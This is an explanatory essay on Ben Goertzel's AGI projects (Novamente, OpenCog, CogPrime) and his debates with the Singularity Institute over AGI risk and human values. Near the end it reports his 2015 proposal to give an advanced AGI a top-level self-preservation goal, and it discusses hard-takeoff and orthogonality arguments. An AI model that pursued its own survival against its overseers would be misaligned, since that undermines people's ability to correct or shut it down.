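# Ben Goertzel's Blog Writing on Novamente, OpenCog and the Design of General AI

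## Narrow AI, general AI and the Novamente engine, 2001 to 2008

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and AI researcher who has worked since the late 1980s towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, at or above human level. After a doctorate at Temple University and eight years as a professor, he moved into industry. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he lists his successive systems as Webmind (1997 to 2001), the Novamente engine (2001 to 2008), the open-source OpenCog project and its redesigned successor, Hyperon. Webmind was also a company, founded by Goertzel, that grew to more than 120 employees. Far fewer people worked on the engine at Novamente LLC, the firm he ran next. Goertzel (2007) counted three full time in a talk printed early that year.

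During this work he also kept a blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, at first on his personal website. The entries from 2005 mix AI with quantum theory, time travel and complaints about academic publishing. In a December 2005 post, *A General Theory of the Development of Forms*, he called Novamente's high-level design basically complete. A few days earlier he had started a second, more magazine-like blog and reserved the Multiverse for personal experience and opinion. The posts are a good guide to what he thought of his design and its prospects, but his papers and essays are more useful for understanding how it worked.

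### Two kinds of AI

Narrow AI is software built or trained for one kind of task. In an interview printed in *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), Goertzel said that a programmer has to change a narrow program before it can handle a new kind of problem, whereas an AGI would understand itself and its situation well enough to learn the new domain on its own. His example in UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007) was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could not play checkers or Go and could not apply anything it had learned about chess to another field.

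Goertzel told Nason that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the computer designer Danny Hillis took the opposite view. They held that intelligence is "a lot of little things", so researchers can solve many small problems with narrow programs and then combine the solutions. Goertzel doubted that this would work, and called AGI and narrow AI "qualitatively very different problems".

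In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a conference paper from 2006 or later, Goertzel gives low odds to any system that combines the best components from separate teams, because the parts of a mind have to be designed in detail with the behaviour of the whole in view. In the 2007 talk, he adds that his firm had used pieces of Novamente in consulting projects for the National Institutes of Health and the US Army's intelligence command, but that the pattern mining and language analysis these customers wanted never got to the essence of the general AI problem.

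Novamente has many parts, so the disagreement is about whether people can make the parts separately and join them afterwards. The consulting work does not settle this, because it shows that customers will pay for narrow tools, which Minsky and Hillis could readily accept. Goertzel's own practice was also less strict than the slogan. In a post of 2 December 2005, he was delighted to find close mathematical parallels between his commercial programs for learning rules of meaning from text and Novamente's attempts to learn what physical objects do.

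### The Novamente design

Goertzel based the design on a philosophy he calls patternism, the subject of *The Hidden Pattern* (2006). In patternism, a mind is a collection of patterns that can recognise patterns in itself and in the world, especially patterns about which actions will produce which results. He thought Novamente was one of many architectures that would fit this philosophy.

The Easter egg paper describes a network of weighted, labelled nodes and links, called Atoms, that holds what the system knows, including shapes it has just perceived, general concepts and ways of doing things. Each Atom has a truth value with two numbers, a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. The probability alone would not distinguish a coin that came up heads once in two tosses from one that came up heads five hundred times in a thousand. Each Atom also has a short-term and a long-term importance.

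Several learning methods act on this shared store. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) reason with uncertain statements, MOSES evolves small programs, and a simulated economy allocates processor time and memory among Atoms. Another process, map formation, implements the philosophy by finding patterns in the system's own activity and storing them in its memory. In Goertzel's example from the talk, the nodes for cat, mouse, tail and furry are repeatedly used together, so the system creates a new node for the whole group and can then reason about it as one concept. Goertzel hoped that the same kind of loop, run on the system's own behaviour, would in time produce a model of the system itself.

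Goertzel told Nason that PLN, MOSES or the attention economy could each lead to a thinking machine in principle. In practice, he said, each would run out of computing resources, because the amount it needs grows exponentially as problems get more complex. His remedy was to let the methods pass subproblems to one another, so that this exponential growth would begin only with very large problems. The design depended mainly on this cooperation working, and it was also the least finished part. When he wrote the Easter egg paper, PLN and MOSES worked but were not yet fully integrated, and the attention economy existed only as an incomplete prototype.

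Goertzel thought his design was hard to explain and that this was costing him money. On 2 December 2005, after a frustrating day of presenting his bioinformatics methods to medical researchers, he wrote that Novamente was "one or two orders of magnitude subtler" than those methods, and that nobody else, including his own team, had appreciated most of the subtlety. Some potential investors had recently declined to make a serious offer, and he suspected that one reason was their failure to grasp the design. He wrote that a small, brilliant team could reach AGI in three to eight years, but accepted that nobody might ever pay for one. He joked that this would doom him to "Babbagedom", after Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers who never finished one. That October, he had reported that a publisher rejected a draft of his Novamente book without review after an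 AI professor remarked that anything so broad could hardly be serious academic work. Goertzel granted that the draft contained "only a handful of experimental results".

That admission probably matters more than the editor's manners. In 2005 an outsider had no good way to tell whether the design was too subtle to grasp or too little tested to back, and only a working engine could have settled the question. Goertzel described the system as roughly half complete in June 2004, and as maybe 40 percent complete in the 2007 talk. Both figures are rough, and the design may have grown in between, but a spare-time project funded by consulting was clearly not nearing completion quickly. His forecasts stayed bold. In the talk he named 2020 for powerful AGI, or as little as five years if Novamente got the money and everything went right. By October 2007 he was telling Nason that a Singularity, a runaway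 acceleration of technology driven by smarter-than-human minds, was "not an absurdity" by 2015.

### Why give it a body?

Goertzel divided making an AGI into two jobs, building the software and then teaching the "baby mind" that results. The question of how to teach it led him to embodiment, which means giving an AI a virtual or robotic body through which it perceives, acts and is taught. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) places himself between two camps. Doug Lenat's Cyc project hoped to do without a body by writing out common sense as a vast list of logical statements. In the other camp, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it senseless to consider intelligence apart from a body, and roboticists such as Rodney Brooks worked upwards from simple machines. Goertzel thought that a mind does not strictly need a body, but that a body makes teaching so much easier that it would be foolish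 to go without one.

Much of his case rests on symbol grounding, which means connecting words and abstractions to the concrete things and cases they stand for. Cyc listed fourteen senses of "in", each with its own logical definition, but he thought it still missed what people mean by the word. A system that has moved among objects can compare a new case with thousands of remembered cases of one thing being in another. He also thought a mind could learn to plan by learning to steer a body towards goals, and that modelling its physical self would prepare it to model its own thinking.

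Goertzel disagreed with the roboticists about relying on the body alone. Work on robots tended to get stuck on engineering problems before it reached cognition. So he proposed combining experience in one or more worlds, conversation, and prepared knowledge loaded in directly, preferably in simple English.

His example is the sentence "Ben gave Izabela the ball". To infer that Izabela now has the ball, the system needs the rule that after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y, which a person can tell it. It is harder to infer whether Ben still has the ball, because if Ben gives Izabela a cold he may well keep it, and no one could list every such exception in advance. The system would have to learn the exceptions by watching people give things. But it would be correcting a rule it already had, which is much easier than discovering one from nothing.

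Goertzel saw that this could fail if the patterns the system extracts from perception differed in form from those it extracts from sentences, because the system could not then use either to correct the other. He believed Novamente could make the two forms match and expected to find out within a few years.

### Lessons in AGISim

Work on AGISim, a simulated world for Novamente, began in May 2004. It ran on an open-source video game engine. The AI controlled one humanoid figure, a human teacher controlled another, and the two could talk through a chat window. In *Patterns, Hypergraphs and Embodied General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2006) outlined a curriculum for AGISim that loosely followed the stages of child development described by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget.

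In the first stage, the infantile, Novamente was to name objects, ask for them, fetch them, find hidden ones and play tag, taught only through its interactions with the teacher's figure. The teacher would then add language, always tied to what the two figures were doing, until the system could learn from ordinary conversation. In the talk Goertzel named the later stages: the concrete stage, with a richer stock of mental representations and operations; the formal stage, with abstract reasoning and hypotheses; and the reflective stage, with full understanding of itself. The system was to master each stage before moving on. The eventual goal was an "artificial scientist", and Goertzel's working hypothesis was that science needs no mental mechanisms beyond those a child needs to hunt for Easter eggs in a flexible and socially aware way.

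The 2006 paper's worked example is object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In a July 2005 post, Goertzel had used a mirage to explain how a mind might arrive at this idea. A traveller sees a lake, walks to it and finds sand. Lakes rarely vanish, so the traveller needs an explanation. Either deserts contain a special kind of lake that disappears on approach, or things seen from afar can differ from things seen close up. The second idea also explains many other experiences, so a mind that prefers simple explanations will adopt it.

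An infant who watches a hand pass behind a chair and come out the other side can reason in the same way. The simplest model of what the infant has seen implies that the hand would have been visible all along from a different position. Believing that the hidden hand exists is the same as accepting this counterfactual. Object permanence therefore requires the ability both to generalise from momentary impressions to lasting things and to reason about experiences one has not had.

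In AGISim the teacher hid an object and checked whether the AI remembered that it still existed. Piaget devised a harder test, in which an experimenter hides a toy several times in place A, then in place B while the infant watches. Young infants keep searching at A, which Piaget attributed to an immature grasp of object permanence. But as Scientific American's *Perseverating on Perseverative Error* observes, psychologists have produced new explanations of the error almost as often as they have replicated it. A correct search is therefore an ambiguous sign of object permanence even in a child, and it is surely at least as ambiguous in a program.

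The Easter egg paper reports that the partial system could play fetch and tag, match words to objects and do Piaget's A-and-B task "in various cases". Robust performance was still a conjecture. The same paper describes a small experiment directly relevant to the worry about matching perception to language. MOSES learned from experience in the simulated world that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is more or less near C. The experimenters then typed in English sentences saying that China is near Korea and somewhat near Pakistan. PLN combined these facts with the rule and concluded that Korea is slightly near Pakistan. The system had applied a rule learned from perception to facts stated in language, and one learning method had used another's result. However, only one result passed between the methods, and a separate language program had already translated the sentences into logic, a shortcut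 Goertzel himself called "cheating".

### The virtual pets

In 2007 Novamente turned from consulting to developing animals for online virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people meet through animated figures called avatars. That September it announced a partnership with the Electric Sheep Company, a developer for such worlds. According to HowStuffWorks, Goertzel said that the firm already had a "fully functioning animal brain", and the plan was to sell dogs and monkeys first, then talking parrots, and finally virtual babies that would grow up in the virtual world. HowStuffWorks dated the first sales to October 2007, but Digital Trends described the October event as an unveiling at a trade conference, and in March 2008 the release was still some months off.

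*Virtual pets that can learn*, a March 2008 press report that a robotics blog reposted in 2010, describes what the company could show by then. A man tells a virtual dog to sit. The dog tilts its head, then lies down, and he scolds it. He then sits down himself and tells the dog to try. It sits, and he praises it.

The teacher typed a message announcing a lesson called "sit". The dog watched his avatar and copied some of what it did, without knowing which parts mattered. Its programmers had built in a desire for praise, so it kept the variations that earned "good dog" and dropped those that earned "bad dog". The dog had no trouble seeing, because Second Life supplied the three-dimensional coordinates of every object and it could pick out the avatar's legs by their geometry. Goertzel had programmed the correspondence between human legs and the dog's. He said he had also taught his dogs to fetch,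 to dribble a ball and fake a shot, and to dance a few steps, all by showing them how.

His claim that an owner could teach such a pet almost anything went well beyond these tricks. The dogs ran on "simplified versions" of the engine, according to *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008), so they are also weak evidence for Novamente as a whole.

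Goertzel was drawn to the pets mainly because of their owners, potentially millions of people who might teach a young AI for fun. Virtual worlds also cost less than robots. He reminded Nason how clever Google had become by exploiting the links that people put in their web pages, but he acknowledged that much would depend on how many users had a reason to teach "the right stuff in the right way". A note to his 2004 essay had already dismissed Mindpixel, a database of common-sense facts contributed by the public, as mostly useless, because web surfers with childish senses of humour had filled it with junk that the rating system had not weeded out. A pet that learns from praise has some protection, since its owner has to live with the result, but an owner could still praise bad behaviour for being funny.

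Other researchers doubted that a virtual world offered enough to learn from. Stephen Grand, creator of the artificial-life game Creatures, liked Novamente's approach but compared learning from the sensory information in Second Life to painting a picture "while looking through a drinking straw". His remark appears in *Could the fusion of games, virtual worlds and artificial intelligence take us* (2010), another repost, alongside Goertzel's hope of teaching the pets simple language. Goertzel had told Nason that the limit would be the design and the teaching, not the simplicity of the environment. His best argument for this, in the 2004 essay, is that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, developed a full understanding of the world mostly through touch. But Keller had skin and a human brain, while the virtual dog knew the objects around it only by their coordinates. The same essay also calls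 real-world perception a very valuable complement to simulated worlds because those worlds were so simple. On language, Grand's doubt seems better founded, since Goertzel's own account of a word like "in" depends on a rich store of physical experience.

Deb Roy, an AI researcher at MIT, liked the ideas too, but worried that owners would tire of training their pets. He also asked what results showed that Goertzel's team was making progress "compared to people who have tried similar things". Novamente's servers would address the first concern by pooling what all the pets learned, so that a trick one dog had mastered would come more easily to the next, but the company offered no comparison with earlier systems.

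## How OpenCog was meant to think, 2008 to 2017

In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues started OpenCog, an open-source software framework for building many kinds of AI systems. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008) describe it in *Probabilistic Logic Networks* as a sister project of the Novamente engine. CogPrime is Goertzel's design for one particular mind, which he meant to build on OpenCog. Goertzel (2012) points out in *CogPrime* that other people could use OpenCog for quite different designs, and that someone could build CogPrime on other software. A useful program built with OpenCog is therefore not necessarily a step towards CogPrime.

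CogPrime is based on the assumption that a mind needs several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. It handles facts, skills, remembered episodes, perceptions, attention and goals separately. Goertzel accepted that one uniform method could do all of this in principle, but thought it would be far too slow on real computers. He did not offer the design as a model of the brain.

### From a goal to a procedure

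One of Goertzel's examples is a virtual dog whose owner says "fetch" when there is a ball nearby. The dog's knowledge is stored in the AtomSpace, OpenCog's shared network of nodes and links, which are called Atoms. A link can join more than two nodes and can point to other links, so the network can hold statements about statements. In one example, a link classes Ben Goertzel as incompetent and a second link limits the claim to golf. Most Atoms have no English name. As in Novamente, each Atom has a truth value and two measures of importance.

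Programs can also be written as Atoms. In *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), a rule consists of a pattern to look for in the AtomSpace, a pattern to add if the first is found, and a formula for the truth value of the new Atoms.

To choose an action, the system looks for statements of the form "Context and Procedure imply Goal". Such a statement means that carrying out the procedure in that context will achieve the goal with some probability. In the dog's case, the context is a ball and the word "fetch", the goal is to please the owner, and the procedure is missing. In other cases, a different term is missing. A hungry dog that knows begging has worked before can look for a context that suits it, probably one with a friendly person. It may also adopt the subgoal of following other dogs, because they often head for their food.

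OpenCog's design relies mainly on MOSES to find the missing procedure. Moshe Looks designed MOSES in his doctoral thesis, *Competent Program Evolution* (2006). Evolving programs by random change is difficult because a small edit can ruin a program, while very different programs can do the same thing. Engineers can make the search easier by designing a special representation for each problem, and Looks set out to automate that step.

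MOSES strips out a program's redundant code by reducing it to a standard form, and treats certain points in it as adjustable "knobs". In the dog's program, one knob might decide whether the dog picks up the ball and another whether it walks back to the owner. A program with its knobs defines a deme, a small population of variants. MOSES scores the variants and searches for the best settings. *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017), which applied MOSES to geographical data, lists several ways to search. Hill climbing makes small changes and keeps those that help. Bayesian optimisation builds a probability model of the good candidates found so far and draws new candidates from it.

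The model is useful because knobs often matter in combination. Picking up the ball achieves little unless the dog also walks back with it. Blind mutation will keep separating the two steps, but a good model records that they go together. Demes also compete. According to *Patterns of Cognition* (2021), MOSES removes those that seem likely to fail and copies those that seem likely to succeed. CogPrime also provides for an internal simulation where the dog can test candidates, so it need not try every one on its owner.

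### Will it work?

Suppose MOSES proposes dropping the ball at the owner's feet. PLN then has to estimate how likely this is to earn praise, and it can do so by deduction. Let A be the occasions when the dog drops the ball at the owner's feet, B those when the owner gets the ball back, and C those when he praises the dog. The strength s_AB is the probability of B given A, s_BC is the probability of C given B, and s_B and s_C are the overall probabilities of B and C. Goertzel and colleagues give this formula for the probability of C given A:

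s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Suppose the owner gets the ball after 80 percent of such drops (s_AB = 0.8) and praises the dog 90 percent of the time when he gets it (s_BC = 0.9). Over all occasions, he gets the ball 30 percent of the time (s_B = 0.3) and praises the dog 40 percent of the time (s_C = 0.4). The first part of the formula is the chance that he gets the ball and then praises the dog, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

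The rest covers the drops after which the ball rolls away. Praise follows a returned ball on 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all occasions, which leaves 0.13 for praise without a returned ball. The ball is not returned on 0.7 of all occasions, so the chance of praise on one of them is 0.13/0.7, or about 0.19. Multiplying this by the 0.2 chance that the ball rolls away gives about 0.04, which brings the total to about 0.76.

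The formula follows from elementary probability if A and C are independent once we know whether B happened. Here that means the owner cares only about whether he gets the ball. If he dislikes bending down for it, 0.76 is too high, and nothing in the formula shows the error.

The result is a strength, PLN's term for the probability. Its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the weight of evidence behind that probability. A strength of 0.6 is a tentative estimate if its confidence is 0.2, and meaningless if its confidence is 0.

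PLN's usual truth value is a more elaborate one that gives an interval and the probability that the estimate will fall inside it after a set number of further observations. Goertzel and colleagues explain this with two gamblers. One sets a price on the next event, and the other bets on what that price will be once the first has seen more evidence. When there is little evidence so far, the second gambler should expect the price to move a lot.

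PLN's rules determine which conclusions the system may draw, but not which it should draw first. Goertzel and colleagues call making that choice by far the hardest part of building PLN, because the possible chains of inference multiply quickly. Attention allocation was meant to help. An Atom's short-term importance governs its share of processing, and its long-term importance governs its place in memory. When an Atom is useful to a process, the process raises the Atom's short-term importance, some of which then spreads to associated Atoms, perhaps from "ball" to "owner". Atoms whose short-term importance is above a threshold form the attentional focus, a kind of working memory. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the successor system, says that tuning can avoid "obsessive-compulsiveness or scatter-brainedness". Goertzel conceded that methods that need more computation might allocate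 attention more accurately.

### Cognitive synergy

Even with good attention allocation, a process will sometimes run out of promising steps. Cognitive synergy is Goertzel's hypothesis that general intelligence depends on different mental processes helping each other when one gets stuck. In *CogPrime* he calls this the "secret sauce" that AI had so far lacked.

Goertzel imagines a robot at a preschool trying to work out whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. PLN works backwards from the question. It lists the rules and stored facts that might answer it, estimates each one's chance of success from similar past inferences, and follows up the promising ones. If none looks promising, the robot can list the people who became regulars and those who did not, and use MOSES to find a procedure that tells the two groups apart.

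In one thought experiment, MOSES might discover that older men wearing ties tend not to come back. If Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, the rule does not quite apply, but PLN can extend it by reasoning that a tuxedo is a similar kind of formal dress and that Bob probably won't return either. The system has to convert knowledge from one form to another to use PLN this way, which Goertzel says can take a lot of computing resources, so it is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than continuing without PLN.

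Goertzel (2018) tries to make this precise in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, first circulated in 2017. The paper uses category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them. A process is stuck to the extent that it cannot identify a reliable way to move the system closer to its goals. For each pattern the process might produce, Goertzel multiplies four numbers: how far the pattern leads to the goals, the confidence in that figure, the estimated chance that the process will produce the pattern, and the confidence in that estimate. Stuckness is 1 minus the largest product. If the best pattern scores 0.8 on all four, the product is only about 0.41 and the process is still 0.59 stuck.

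He then defines an index of synergy between two processes, based on how often exactly one of them is stuck. But a high score doesn't show that the other process can help. A chess program and a weather model would get stuck at different times and be no use to each other. Goertzel addresses this in a separate conjecture, that synergetic processes can translate each other's half-finished work with little computation but are not so alike that they get stuck together. He also conjectures that translating a problem for another process, solving it there and translating the answer back will often take much less computation than solving it directly. In his example, a system trying to get from "Bob is nice" to "Bob is helpful" by logic may do better to translate the problem for evolutionary learning.

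The paper does not prove these conjectures or calculate the index for a working system. Goertzel calls his application of the theory to PrimeAGI, the new name for CogPrime, "hand-wavy" and leaves the detailed analysis to a later paper. The theory also assumes that each process chooses its next step from patterns in the system's own history, but OpenCog did not yet do this systematically.

### What existed, and what the rest would cost

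In October 2010 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented maybe 40 percent of CogPrime, depending on how one measured it. His estimates for Novamente in 2004 and 2007 were at least as high, so these rough figures do not suggest steady progress toward completion. He added that the team had chosen what to build largely to suit Novamente's commercial projects.

*CogPrime* describes what the software had done by about 2012. Virtual dogs running on an OpenCog variant called the OpenPetBrain had learned tricks, responded to commands and questions in English, and used memories of their explorations. Goertzel granted that their intelligence was not closely comparable to a real dog's. Preliminary experiments in 2009 and 2010 used a small humanoid robot, the Nao, but the link between OpenCog and the software for perception and movement was "extremely simplistic". A newer project aimed to have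 characters in a Minecraft-like game watch someone build steps to reach a high object and then apply the idea elsewhere, or find another way up if there were no blocks. The program that turned Atoms into English could produce only simple sentences.

The parts also had practical uses on their own. MOSES analysed biological and financial data, and PLN combined statements from different medical abstracts into new hypotheses. These uses are decent evidence that the parts worked, but not much evidence for synergy, because neither required one learning method to help another that was stuck.

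Goertzel's 2010 plan for the rest called for 33 people: about ten AI developers, five programmers for infrastructure, five for robotics and five for virtual worlds, with the remainder in support and management. He put the cost at $5 million a year in the United States, or $25 million over five years, based on an average of $130,000 per person plus equipment and an office. Working abroad could reduce the total to between $10 million and $13 million. He expected the project to produce an "AGI toddler", which people could then teach and study. He thought this might take three to eight years, but he was sure that dramatic progress would be visible within three to five.

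By then Goertzel had already set a date for the larger goal. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on that year's Singularity Summit, says that he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left. The condition was "if we really tried". The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes another talk from the series, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". The countdown ended in 2016, but PrimeAGI was still under construction in the synergy paper. Goertzel could fairly reply that nobody had tried on the scale he wanted, since in 2010 he had prospective funding for only a handful of full-time people. Because of that condition, the missed date does not refute the design, but the forecast was also very hard to prove wrong.

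### The argument from "tricky" synergy

Goertzel said in 2010 that potential backers respected the project but lacked confidence in it, and that only an amazing demonstration was likely to win them over. Eight months later he argued that such a demonstration might be impossible until the system was nearly finished.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suppose for illustration that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might do almost nothing. They also make a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy, that for any given task some much simpler program will do better than the six components. Parts that have to cooperate are harder to build than parts that work alone, and this matched their experience with OpenCog. If they are right, narrow AI will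 do better on any interim test, and developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results".

The argument explains how a sound design could have weak results for years, but it gives an outsider no reason to expect success, because a design that will never work would have them too. It also fits badly with the 2010 plan, which promised visible progress well before the toddler was certain to be finished. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they wanted to avoid testing and said they would celebrate if anyone found a compelling way to measure partial progress.

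In the comments, Josh Jordan suggested the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of text. Goertzel replied that tweaking existing compressors would bring small gains and something like a human mind would bring very large ones, with perhaps no feasible progress in between. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, expected that a small improvement in behaviour could require a huge and perhaps unfindable change in the mechanism, inside single components as well as between them. He proposed staying close to the human mind, where evolution had already produced a design that responds more smoothly to changes. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky internally too, but thought careful analysis could still find a design that worked.

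Loosemore also proposed judging a system by how it had learned its skills. He would take an AI that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen seriously only if it had a history of learning up to that point. Goertzel objected that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it in stages.

Three years earlier, in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), Goertzel had been more willing to propose tests. He suggested one set in which AGIs would take existing online school courses, and a series of AGI Preschool Tests for systems with a virtual or robotic body, which he thought would be more immediately useful. The preschool tests would cover several kinds of intelligence, with an emphasis on learning. He already considered partial progress much harder to assess than final success, but he treated this as a reason to design better tests. By 2011 he suspected that the difficulty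 might be inherent in general intelligence.

Later in the same comments, however, he described a test that might work. Examiners would give several AGI systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. Developers could not prepare a narrow program for each task, so the test might avoid the problem that he and Wigmore had described. Goertzel predicted that most AGI systems would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve suddenly at first and steadily after that. This is a real prediction, but a developer whose system is still failing can always say that it has not reached the critical level.

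A smaller test could have used only MOSES and PLN. If MOSES can help PLN when it gets stuck, the two together should solve some problems that neither can solve alone with the same computing power. Because this test compares the pair with OpenCog's own parts rather than with a purpose-built narrow program, tricky synergy is a much weaker excuse for failing it. OpenCog had working versions of both methods, but *CogPrime* and the synergy paper present this kind of help as something the system could do, without reporting how often it succeeded.

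## How an OpenCog mind was to acquire human values, 2008 to 2018

Goertzel expected an OpenCog mind to learn humane values by growing up among people. Programmers would give it some initial goals and the capacity for empathy, and it would learn what those goals meant from its teachers and daily life with them. He did not believe anyone could prove in advance that a powerful AGI would be safe, or reduce human values to a formula for it to follow.

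In a 2008 blog post, Goertzel divided empathy into inference and simulation. Inference means working out what someone probably feels from their behaviour and from background knowledge. Simulation means using the machinery that produces one's own feelings to reproduce someone else's. People do this without noticing. For example, an observer's pupils shrink in response to a sad person's smaller pupils. He said his own designs dealt with inference and simulation separately and then with how they interact. He thought other AI researchers had paid very little attention to simulation.

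Goertzel suggested that AIs able to empathise with people might be more likely to go on valuing human life and happiness once they were much cleverer than humans. Inferring what people feel would not be enough, since a swindler also needs to know what his victim feels. Simulating those feelings is more promising, because another person's pain becomes partly one's own. But the system would still need goals that gave it a reason to relieve that pain instead of looking away, and most of the later argument was about those goals.

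### The "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of AGI, helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008, and Goertzel was for a time the Institute's director of research. By 2010, people influenced by the Institute were writing on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. He replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He described the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

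The strongest version of the Institute's case starts from the huge range of possible minds, very few of which would care whether humans survived. Aiming for human values reduces the danger but does not remove it, because those values are complex and a system that got them slightly wrong might pursue the wrong version with superhuman ability. If the system could also rapidly make itself more intelligent, which the Institute called a hard takeoff, nobody would have time to correct the error.

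Goertzel doubted that human values were so fragile, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He also doubted that a safety proof was feasible. A proof would need a precise definition of safety, but people know their values largely through habit, empathy and remembered cases. He also suspected that any mind able to run on affordable computers would be partly unpredictable. So he proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People would then use the results to develop a theory that would help them decide what to do next.

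Goertzel answered the point about possible minds in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director. He said that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, though more inclined than humans to choose its actions rationally, and then raise it with care and make it part of society.

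This answers the argument about random minds well, but the argument about small errors less well. A carefully taught mind would probably start much closer to human values than a random one, but the Institute worried that this might not be close enough. The history of human values does little to settle the question, because the people whose values changed all had human brains and human abilities. But the Institute had not shown that small errors would be fatal. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea to his satisfaction.

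The two men also disagreed about whether intelligence limits the goals a mind is likely to have. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser defended the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel cared more about what was likely in practice, and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that a mind's level of intelligence affects which goals it is likely to have. He did not expect a superintelligence to devote itself to something as stupid as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would also depend on less deliberate processes, and he thought these would lead it away from such a goal.

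Muehlhauser could not see why an intelligent system would give up a goal because the goal was stupid, since keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument. His idea also creates a problem for his plan, because processes that can lead a mind to drop a goal about Mickey Mouse might also lead it to drop kindness. At the end of the dialogue, he said he had a strong intuition that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but could fully argue only that it "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

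### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, developed this modest claim into nine proposals for making an AGI significantly more likely than not to act for human benefit, though they offered no guarantee. Three concern the mind itself: the ability to acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge, teaching suited to its stage of development, and a stable system of goals. The rest concern its surroundings. They advised developers to keep its early self-improvement slow and involve people in it, connect it closely to the internet and its users, and help people with opposing views find common ground. They also advised creating a community of AGIs that could correct one another, developing ethical theory alongside the software, and starting soon, while computers were still slow enough to give theorists time to keep up.

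The first method links ethics to OpenCog's six kinds of memory. Suppose a young AGI takes a block from a playmate, who starts to cry. Its episodic memory might recall an earlier quarrel and what the teacher said about it. Its sensorimotor memory could mirror the playmate's distress, and its declarative memory might supply a rule about sharing. Procedural memory would hold the habit of giving things back. Attentional memory would help it notice the crying while busy building, and intentional memory would help it weigh its tower against its other goals. Goertzel and Pitt thought an ethically mature mind had to balance all six.

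The teaching was to follow stages, like the earlier Piagetian curriculum, so the AGI would learn to share before anyone explained the abstract idea of justice to it. Teachers had to follow their own rules in front of the AGI and give reasons for their praise and blame. If it saw a teacher break a rule, it could ask why and perhaps learn an exception. Goertzel and Pitt planned for human players to do this teaching in a shared game world, where the AGI could also watch how the players treated one another.

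OpenCog's goal system was a deliberate departure from the human model. People drop goals, pursue conflicting ones, misjudge what they really want and often abuse power when they have it. OpenCog would instead have explicit top-level goals, derive subgoals from them, and devote a significant share, but not all, of its activity to pursuing them. The top-level goals were to be relatively stable, and a network of related concepts would give each one its meaning and make it harder to remove.

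Goertzel and Pitt wanted people with opposing views to choose these goals together, rather than leave the choice to experts or machines alone. These people would talk at length, with the help of new internet tools, until they arrived at a blend that kept enough of what mattered to each side. Goertzel and Pitt preferred this to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, to have a program work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. None of this was yet part of OpenCog. Its game characters had demands such as energy, certainty and company, but Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness.

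### The goals of 2015

Goertzel's most specific proposal is a blog post of November 2015, *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*. It lists eight top-level goals for an advanced system:

- Joy: as much pleasure as possible for sentient beings across the universe.
- Growth: the creation of as much new pattern as possible throughout the universe.
- Choice: as much ability as possible for sentient beings to make choices.
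- Continuity: the persistence of patterns over time.
- Novelty: new information in the system's own perceptions, actions and thoughts.
- Human pleasure and fulfilment: how pleased and fulfilled humans as a whole appear to be.
- Human pleasure with the AGI: how pleased people appear to be with the system and their dealings with it.
- Self-preservation: the survival of the system, perhaps counting copies and later versions that develop gradually from it.

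The first four come from Cosmism, the philosophy of his book *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and he added the others for practical reasons. Each system would give the goals its own weights. More weight on Continuity and less on Growth would make a system more conservative. Only two of the eight goals are specifically about humans, so much depends on the weights. A system that gave nearly all its weight to Joy might prefer a universe full of contented machines.

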